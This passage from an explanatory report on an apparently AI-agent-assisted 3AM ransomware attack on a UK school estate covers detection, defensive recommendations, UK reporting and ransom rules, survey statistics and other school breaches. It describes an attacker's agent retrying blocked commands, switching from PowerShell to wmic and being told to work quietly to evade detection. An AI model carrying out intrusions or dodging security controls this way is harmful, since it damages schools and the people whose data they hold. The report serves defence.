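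Leak sites name victims but don't record how they were attacked. The Gentlemen claimed 356 victims in the third quarter and INC claimed 109, together 16% of the total. Some of their affiliates used Phantom, but the lists don't show which victims an agent attacked. The rise in the total could equally have come from new affiliates or from a serious flaw in a widely used product.

AI could also change ransomware without changing the number of victims. A gang might attack the same number of organisations with fewer people, or reach further into each one. Even if a model helped the attacker join three domains instead of encrypting one, the school estate would still appear in the statistics as a single victim.

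A percentage of attacks that involved AI would be more useful, provided whoever calculated it had examined the attacks and defined what counts as AI. In October 2026, the CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave such a figure. (Bitdefender's 84% is the share of attacks that used built-in tools, which is a different measure.) "Linked" could cover both an agent inside the victim's network and a chatbot that corrected the spelling in a fraudulent email. If 79 out of 100 attackers had used AI only for their emails and five had used an agent for the intrusion, the figure would still be 84%, but only five attacks would resemble what Bitdefender described.

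## How such an attack can be detected and limited

A school can defend itself without knowing whether an attacker uses AI, because the attacker still has to steal passwords, reach other machines and run commands on them. Coker lists Bitdefender's five recommendations, all of which concern these ordinary steps.

### Bitdefender's recommendations and the steps they address

The advice most likely to have limited the damage is to use different administrator accounts for each domain and never store powerful credentials for several domains in one place. The attacker needed administrator rights at both ends of each trust, so someone who found only Northgate's passwords on Northgate's backup server would have to steal Southgate's separately. Separate accounts mean more work for a small IT team, which may be tempted to use the same password for all of them and lose the benefit.

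Bitdefender also advises schools to treat backup systems as a target and review their backup strategy "for malicious intent". This presumably means planning for an intruder who wants to destroy the backups, as well as for fires and broken disks. *Fylde Coast Academy*, a case study by the Department for Education (DfE), describes a September 2024 attack on an academy trust in which ransomware encrypted all the backup storage attached to the network. Backups that nobody can alter would survive such an attack, but they would not have stopped the password theft of 10 September. A school can make such theft harder by restricting who can log in to the backup server and giving the backup program's accounts as few rights as possible.

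Restricting remote execution would have helped on 12 and 13 September, when the attacker used a database server to send commands to other machines. If those machines had accepted remote commands only from the IT team's computers, the attacker's commands would have failed even with the right password. DfE's *Active Learning Trust* describes how the trust built a separate network for its administrators' devices after an attack in July 2024, which makes such a rule easier to enforce. Bitdefender also recommends restricting administrative shares, the hidden network folders through which an administrator can open another computer's drives. That could have hindered the encryption if the attacker carried it out over the network.

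Another recommendation is to block command shells and interpreters, such as PowerShell, on machines that never use them. This might have stopped the database program from opening a command line. The IT team would first need to check that no backup job or update depends on them. Blocking only one tool may achieve little, since the attacker switched from PowerShell to wmic within a minute.

Finally, Bitdefender, which sells security software, recommends installing it on every machine. This would have covered the unmanaged host from which the attacker reached 50 others. Microsoft (2026), which also sells security software, describes an attacker who began on an unmanaged device and already controlled one domain administrator account. Microsoft's product raised alerts on the first day, but on the second the attacker obtained credentials for several powerful accounts. A school therefore needs someone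 to respond to alerts, and a complete list of its machines so that none is left unprotected.

None of the five recommendations is aimed at the original break-in, since nobody knows how it happened.

### Alerts on new trusts and new administrators

Baciu points out that a new domain trust is "a rare change" and easy to alert on. Windows domain controllers can record the creation of a trust as event 4706, so a monitoring program can look for that number without having to assess whether a command is suspicious or whether a person or a model wrote it. A two-way trust should leave a record in both domains.

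An alert for new trusts would produce few false alarms because new trusts are rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that an estate builds two legitimate trusts in ten years and suffers one attack like this one. The IT team would investigate new trusts three times, and one of those would be the attack. Suppose also that each of the estate's 500 computers runs PowerShell ten times a day, and a detection rule wrongly flags one run in a thousand. That produces five false alarms a day, or about 18,000 in ten years. Even if the attack set off a hundred PowerShell alerts, only about one alert in 180 would be real.

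A trust alert comes late, because the attacker already had administrator rights in the domains involved by the time they could build trusts. They could also have tampered with the logs, so the domain controller has to send the alert to another system immediately.

An alert on new domain administrators would have come five days earlier, on Monday 14 September, when staff were probably at work. Such accounts are almost as rare as trusts and just as easy to watch for. The DfE also wants a senior leader or trustee to approve any change to administrators' rights before the IT team makes it. If a school follows this rule, a new administrator account without a matching approval is either a mistake or the work of an intruder, and a technician can find out which with a phone call.

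### Why schools cannot simply block ordinary tools

Bitdefender's finding that 84% of high-severity attacks used built-in tools comes from an analysis it published in June 2025. According to the company's account in The Hacker News' *Living Off the Land* (2025), it examined 700,000 security incidents from its own platform and 90 days of data on legitimate use. Each incident was a set of related events, and the analysts looked at the whole chain of commands. SiliconANGLE's *Bitdefender report finds 84% of major attacks now involve legitimate tools* (2025) gives a similar figure, 85%, from the company's managed detection service. This is weak confirmation because both figures come from Bitdefender and may cover some of the same customers.

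Baciu was still citing the 84% figure in November 2026. The data predate all known ransomware attacks with AI agents, so they cannot show whether agents use built-in tools more or less than people do. However, four of the five most abused tools in the analysis also appeared in the school attack.

TechRadar's *Cybercriminals love this little-known Microsoft tool a lot* reports that, in the same analysis, PowerShell appeared on 73% of machines, not only on administrators' computers. The 84% figure does not mean that 84% of uses of these tools are attacks. A school that blocked PowerShell everywhere would probably break some of its software. PowerShell deserves attention when a database program starts it at the weekend, but not when a technician starts it on a Monday morning.

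### How a model's retries affect detection

If a model handled the failed commands, it probably made the attack easier to notice. Each failed attempt can leave a record on both the machine that sent it and the one that received it, which is why Ladner calls such attacks "loud". AI can also leave useful evidence in files. Northwave found that the scripts in its case helped establish how far the attacker had got and when. Such evidence helps investigators after an attack, but a school needs to see the traces in time to interrupt it.

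Nine retries at intervals of 40 to 101 seconds take between 6 and 15 minutes. If a person needed ten minutes for each retry, they would take an hour and a half. A technician who checks for alerts once an hour would be certain to check during the 90-minute series, but would have only a 10 to 25% chance of checking during the faster one.

Faster retries also make blocking individual commands less useful. Security software that only rejects a command gives an agent like JADEPUFFER an error message to work from. Disabling the account or disconnecting the machine is safer, because the agent then loses the access it needs to try again.

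Future attacks may be harder for schools to detect, because better models will probably make fewer mistakes and an attacker can tell an agent to work quietly, as the Aurora operator did. For now, a rule that flags repeated failures of remote commands from one machine is worth having, and it would also catch a human intruder who makes similar mistakes.

### Who would have seen an alert on Saturday 19 September

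The attacker linked the domains and spread the backdoor account's access in about three hours. An alert about the first domain trust would have given the estate at most that long to stop the spread, and perhaps a little longer to prevent the encryption. Coker does not say whether anyone was watching the network that day.

An alert sent to the IT team's shared inbox at noon on Saturday would have gone unread for 44 hours, until a technician started work at eight on Monday. A text message could have reached the technician within minutes, but they would also have needed a way to act from home and permission to disconnect a school. A monitoring service staffed all weekend would have had the best chance of limiting the attack, provided its contract allowed it to act without first reaching a headteacher.

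At Fylde Coast, the broadband supplier later found a large spike in traffic from the weekend before staff noticed the attack. The attackers had taken about two terabytes, so an alert on unusual traffic might have exposed the theft. Such an alert would probably have missed the theft of the school estate's 40 or so finance files. This is another reason to watch for changes to administrators and trusts.

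The quickest way to limit the damage on 19 September would have been to cut the connections between the domains and to the internet, then disable the backdoor accounts. Deleting the new trusts would not have been enough, because the attacker had two of these accounts and probably other stolen passwords. Cutting the connections on a Saturday would have disrupted few lessons, if any, and is easier for a school that has already divided its network. The Active Learning Trust, where the attack encrypted files across ten sites, concluded that checking its internal firewall rules beforehand would have helped contain it. Its chief operating officer added that a record of how its systems connected would have saved a lot of time.

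### How the advice compares with government standards

The DfE's standards cover schools and colleges in England, so they may not apply to the attacked estate, which could be elsewhere in the UK. Schools should be working towards meeting six core standards by 2030, including *Cyber security*, but the DfE expects them to have many of the cyber security measures, including backups and account controls, in place already. The table compares Bitdefender's advice with the *Cyber security* standard as updated in April 2026.

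| Bitdefender's advice | Nearest DfE measure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate administrators for each domain | Administrator accounts that staff do not use for everyday work | No specific rule for several domains |
| Protect backups from attackers | Three copies on at least two devices, one off site; copies that nobody can change; tests every term | Protects the files but not the passwords in the backup program |
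| Restrict remote execution | Remote access off when not required; a network that limits the spread of malware | No specific rule for commands between internal machines |
| Block shells where nobody uses them | Remove unnecessary software and approve applications | Windows' own tools may escape the review |
| Security software on every machine | Centrally managed, actively monitored anti-malware on all devices | May miss the misuse of legitimate tools, which EDR can record |

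The DfE revised the standard again on 24 June 2026 to reflect new requirements in Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, according to the change log copied by govukdiff (2026). Colleges must hold the certificate under their funding agreements, but schools need not. The standards carry somewhat more weight now that this year's statutory safeguarding guidance refers to them directly, as SWGfL, an online safety charity, notes.

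Unlike Bitdefender's list, the DfE's requirements include measures that could prevent a break-in. Schools must use a second login check for senior leaders and for staff, including IT support, who work with sensitive data. They must also install fixes for serious software flaws within 14 days of their release.

The department tells schools to monitor for attacks and to discuss with IT support how much logging they need, but it does not list the events to watch for. A school could therefore follow the standard and still have no alert for a new trust or administrator.

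The DfE refers schools to the NCSC for more detail on logging and administrator accounts, and recommends the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of malicious activity. The service relies on information from outside the school's network, so it might flag a machine known to be contacting criminals but could not detect a new trust between two domains. The advice on backups is closer to Bitdefender's. The DfE's rule of three copies comes from the NCSC, and Education Business' *How to protect your digital estate* urges schools to keep a recent backup offline.

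### What a school with few IT staff can do first

Many schools could not adopt all of this at once. In Sophos' *Identity-based attacks are responsible for 85% of ransomware in education* (2026), 41% of the schools surveyed cited limited capacity as a factor in the attacks they had suffered. A school with one or two technicians could start with the measures that need little money or maintenance:

1. Set up alerts for new domain administrators and new trusts, and send them to a phone that somebody checks at weekends. Decide in advance who may disconnect the network, and give that person written instructions.
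2. Keep one backup copy that an administrator's password cannot alter or delete, and try restoring from it.
3. List every computer and server, then install security software on those without it or remove them from the network.
4. Find out which passwords the backup system stores, and move any that give control of another domain.

Schools can restrict remote commands and shells later, because a mistake there could interrupt updates or teaching. A school that can't watch its own alerts at weekends may get more from paying for a monitoring service than from buying another security product. Schools should also arrange help before an attack. The risk protection arrangement, a government alternative to commercial insurance, gave Fylde Coast direct access to a team of specialists. To qualify for the arrangement's cyber cover, a school must have a response plan, make backups to the required level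 and have its staff complete the NCSC's free training every year.

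## What followed for UK schools

The school estate's name is not public. Baciu places it in the UK but doesn't give the region or type of school, and neither does Coker. Bitdefender may have agreed to keep the victim anonymous, as security companies often do when publishing investigations.

By early December 2026, no closure, lost teaching, ransom demand, payment or publication of the stolen files had come to light. No police force or regulator had announced any action, and neither the DfE nor the NCSC appears to have commented on the case. The attack may still have had a considerable effect, since a school can lose a week of work or negotiate with criminals without it becoming public.

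### Teaching, the ransom and the stolen files

The effect on teaching depends on which 37 machines the attacker encrypted. It could disrupt every school on the estate if they included the servers that hold registers and lesson files, but would be minor if they were all classroom computers.

According to the DfE, an earlier attack, in July 2024, left staff at the Active Learning Trust unable to open documents and several of its schools unable to get into the system that holds their pupil records. Senior leaders, IT staff and outside specialists spent the next nine days responding, and the trust reset every staff and student password. The school estate hit by 3AM probably needed a similar reset, because the attacker had taken stored passwords and held administrator rights in three domains.

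The attacker almost certainly demanded money, because attackers earn nothing from encryption without a demand and 3AM's program has left a ransom note since its first known version. Nobody has published the note from this attack or the amount demanded.

3AM's leak site offers little evidence of whether the estate paid. At the group's average delay of 86 days, a listing for this attack would not appear until about 14 December. The group could also sell the files privately or keep them instead of publishing them.

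It is also too early to draw conclusions from the lack of regulatory action. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, took about two and a half years to fine the software supplier Advanced for failings that led to a ransomware attack. The attack was in August 2022 and the fine came in March 2025. By early December, only 11 weeks had passed since the attack on the school estate.

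### Whom a school has to tell

The estate had legal duties even if the attack stayed out of the news. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Ransomware that stops a school from opening its pupils' records can cause a reportable breach even if no data is stolen, because the law covers the loss of access to personal data as well as its disclosure.

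The 72 hours include weekends, so if a technician at the imaginary Northgate school confirmed an attack at noon on Saturday, the school would have until noon on Tuesday to report it. Few schools could work out in that time everything an intruder had done over nine days, so the law lets them report what they know and add the rest later.

The duty to tell the people affected has a higher threshold and applies when the breach is likely to put them at high risk, for example of fraud. Whether it applies to the estate therefore depends on what was in the 40 or so finance files. Invoices from a paper supplier would expose hardly anyone, but a single payroll spreadsheet could contain every employee's bank details. The DfE said the data stolen in the 2024 attack on the Fylde Coast academy trust included names, addresses, national insurance numbers and possibly bank details. That attacker took around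 two million files, but the number of files is a poor measure of the risk to any one person.

The estate would also have to consider which files the attacker could have read without copying. An administrator of three domains can open most of the files in them. If the encryptor cleared the event logs, as the 2023 version tried to do, the estate would have struggled to show that the attacker had looked only at finance files.

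Who has to report depends on how the schools are organised. An academy trust is normally legally responsible for the data of all its schools, so it could make one report for all of them. Council-maintained schools are usually responsible for their own data, so several might have to report separately. A company or council team that only runs the schools' computers must alert the schools without undue delay, but the schools decide whether to notify the Information Commissioner and parents.

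These rules rarely require a school to make a public announcement, since it can usually write to the affected people directly. So the estate could have met all its duties and remained anonymous.

The DfE also asks schools in England to report cyberattacks to it. Members of its risk protection arrangement need to contact the arrangement for help with the response, as the Active Learning Trust did when it started its response plan. Schools in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland answer to their own governments, and it is unclear which system applied to the estate.

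### Rules on paying a ransom

Since 2021, the Academy Trust Handbook, which sets the financial rules for academies in England, has required trusts to get the government's approval before paying a ransom. It also supports the National Crime Agency's advice against paying. The handbook does not apply to council-maintained schools, which would have to follow their council's spending rules.

Sanctions law applies to every school, and to private companies too. It is an offence to make money available to a person under UK financial sanctions if the payer knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, who will receive it. In 2023 the UK sanctioned 18 people connected with Trickbot, a cybercrime network closely tied to the Conti ransomware group. Because it is uncertain who runs 3AM, a school that wanted to pay would have to judge whether the group's possible link to Conti gave it reasonable cause to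 suspect that a sanctioned person would get a share. The school would probably know nothing about the affiliate, who would also be paid.

In July 2025, after a public consultation, the Home Office announced that it would ban ransom payments by operators of critical national infrastructure and public bodies, including schools, the NHS and local councils. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported the proposal. Companies outside the ban could still pay but would have to tell the government first. The ban needs legislation, so the announcement did not make payment illegal.

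The argument for a ban is that criminals will lose interest in victims who cannot pay. This works only if attackers know the rule, believe schools will obey it and choose their victims accordingly. An affiliate who buys access to whatever network is for sale may learn only later that it belongs to a school. Having already paid for access, the affiliate may still think a demand is worth trying. Even an affiliate who expects no payment from the school could sell the stolen data.

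A ban on ransom payments would most harm schools with no usable backup. They could no longer buy a key and would have to rebuild their records from paper, email and whatever other organisations hold. Paying does not reliably recover data, though, as JADEPUFFER's lost key suggests. Nobody has said which of the school estate's full backups survived, so it is not known whether it had a usable one.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

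The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in Parliament in November 2025, is separate from the ban and does not cover schools. The bill updates 2018 rules that require organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water to protect their systems and report serious incidents. As introduced, it extends those rules to data centres and to medium-sized and large companies that manage other organisations' IT.

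The bill could still affect a school whose IT is run by one of these companies. The company would have to send its regulator a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and tell customers who were likely to be affected. A team of three technicians employed by the schools would have no such duties. Since it is unclear who ran the school estate's network, it is also unclear whether these duties would have made any difference there.

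### Ofqual's survey of secondary schools

Attacks as severe as the one on the school estate seem to be much rarer than cyber incidents in general. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, published survey figures on 1 October 2026 showing that 27% of secondary schools and colleges had an incident in the 2025–26 academic year (Dyson, 2026, *1 in 4 secondaries hit by cyber-attacks, but numbers improve*). The figures came from a poll by Teacher Tapp, which surveys teachers through an app.

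*More UK Schools Are Recovering Faster from Cyber Incidents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the proportion had fallen for two years in a row and that schools that had an incident were recovering faster. The last column of the table is the share of schools that had an incident multiplied by the share of those schools that did not recover immediately.

| Academic year | Schools with an incident | Affected schools that recovered immediately | All schools that had an incident and did not recover immediately |
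|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 34% | – | – |
| 2024–25 | 29% | 55% | 13% |
| 2025–26 | 27% | 66% | 9% |

The figure in the last column fell by about 30% in a year, much more than the total number of incidents did. "Critical damage" also fell, to 7%. If that is 7% of the affected schools, it is about 2% of all those surveyed. The school estate might have belonged in this group, but the attack came after the academic year the survey covers.

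Muncaster gives the sample as 2,162 schools and 3,775 teachers. For a random sample of *n* schools in which a proportion *p* had an incident, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.27 and *n* = 2,162, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. If the previous year's sample was roughly as large, a difference of at least two points would arise about 14% of the time even if nothing had changed. The drop from 29% to 27% is therefore weak evidence of an improvement over the last year. The seven-point drop over two years and the rise in immediate recovery are both far too large to be sampling error.

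The formula assumes a random sample, but teachers choose to join Teacher Tapp. They may also be unaware of incidents that technicians dealt with quietly. On the school estate, a teacher would probably have learned of the attack only after the encryption. If these problems were about the same each year, they affect the trend less than the level in any one year.

A bigger difficulty is that Muncaster does not give the wording of the question, so it is unclear what counted as an "incident". The term could include a fraudulent email that one teacher opened, a hijacked account or ransomware across a whole trust. Dyson's headline refers to "cyber-attacks", while Muncaster writes of schools "experiencing a cyber incident", which could also cover an accident. Most of the incidents were probably minor, as two thirds of the affected schools recovered immediately. The survey does not show that one secondary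 school in four suffers something like the 3AM attack each year.

The figures also apply to fewer schools than some headlines suggest. Woollacott's (2026) headline, *UK schools are getting better at dealing with cyber attacks*, refers to the whole UK, but according to the article, the data cover schools and colleges across England. Dyson's description is narrower still and leaves out primary schools.

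Ofqual's latest survey covers an academic year that had ended by September 2026, so the fall in incidents is compatible with the NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since then. Next year's survey will be the first to cover the months since September, but teachers will rarely be able to tell whether an attacker used AI.

Of the secondary schools surveyed, 55% reported taking steps to protect themselves, such as adopting a security policy, assessing their risks or setting up backups. Muncaster quotes Mat Pullen of Jamf, which sells software for managing and protecting devices, who was worried about the other 45%. Some of those schools may have had protections that the teachers did not know about, since it would be surprising if nearly half of England's secondary schools had no backups.

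When asked who was mainly responsible for cyber security, 46% of teachers named the IT team, 40% said all staff and 9% said senior leaders. Amanda Swann, Ofqual's executive director of delivery, responded that security is "a leadership responsibility" and recommended regular backups and a clear response plan. Leaders are responsible for some of the decisions that mattered in the attack on the school estate, such as whether to pay for weekend monitoring.

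### The breaches in Powys and Bristol

Two other breaches in 2026 affected groups of schools that relied on a council. No published account appears to connect either of them with 3AM, or to report that the attackers used AI.

Powys County Council in mid Wales found a cyber attack in April and announced it on 4 June. Luxon (2026), in *Students and staff targeted in cyber attack on mid Wales schools*, reports that it affected 13 schools. The attackers took personal data about pupils, staff and other people connected with one of the schools. All 13 stayed open, and the council had found no disruption to teaching. It did not yet know the cause and had not disclosed the cost.

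The council also withheld the names of the schools, citing the sensitivity of the breach, so Bitdefender's case is not the only anonymous one. The council contacted affected people directly. It announced the breach at least five weeks after it was discovered, but this does not show that it was late in telling the Information Commissioner, because such reports are normally confidential.

The Bristol breach was much larger. On 4 November, Tes' *Cyberattack leads to online leak of schools’ data* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen about 320,000 files from a council network that schools used, and that the files were already online. Dozens of schools were affected, and the full extent was not yet clear.

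Reports the next day gave two different numbers of schools, 39 and 88. The lower figure, from Fadilpašić's *Hackers publish over 320,000 files stolen from 39 Bristol schools* (2026), counts the schools whose files the attackers took. فيتو's *تسريب 320 ألف ملف، هجوم سيبراني على 88 مدرسة في بريطانيا* (2026), an Arabic-language article that cites The Sun, describes the 88 as the schools that use Trading with Schools, a platform the council runs. A second Arabic-language report, الإمارات اليوم's *320 ألف ملف مسرّب.. اختراق إلكتروني يطال 88 مدرسة بريطانية* (2026), also gives 88, but it draws on news agencies and so may not be independent of the first.

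The figures of 88 and 39 schools probably differ because 88 schools used the platform and the stolen files had been traced to 39 of them. None of these reports explains the difference, so this is an inference from how each describes its number. If it is right, 39 is the better figure for schools known to have lost data. That figure could still rise, because the council had said it could not yet identify every school and person affected.

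If the council held the files on the schools' behalf, each school would have a legal duty to decide whether to notify the Information Commissioner and the families concerned. A school cannot assess the risk until the council tells it whether its files were stolen. Meanwhile, the council's director of education and skills warned parents to be wary of unexpected messages and calls, which criminals can make more convincing with details from stolen records. The council was working with Avon and Somerset Police and the regional organised crime unit.

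The accounts do not support identifying Bristol as the unnamed school estate in Bitdefender's report, although news of the Bristol leak broke on the day most of the press covered that report. The 3AM attacker copied about 40 finance files, while the Bristol leak contained roughly 8,000 times as many files. Bitdefender also does not mention a council.

The Powys and Bristol breaches also show a weakness in Ofqual's method of counting affected schools. One attack on a shared network can add dozens of schools to the total, while an attack on a single large school adds one. A fall in the percentage could therefore mean either that attackers broke into fewer networks or that the networks they broke into served fewer schools.
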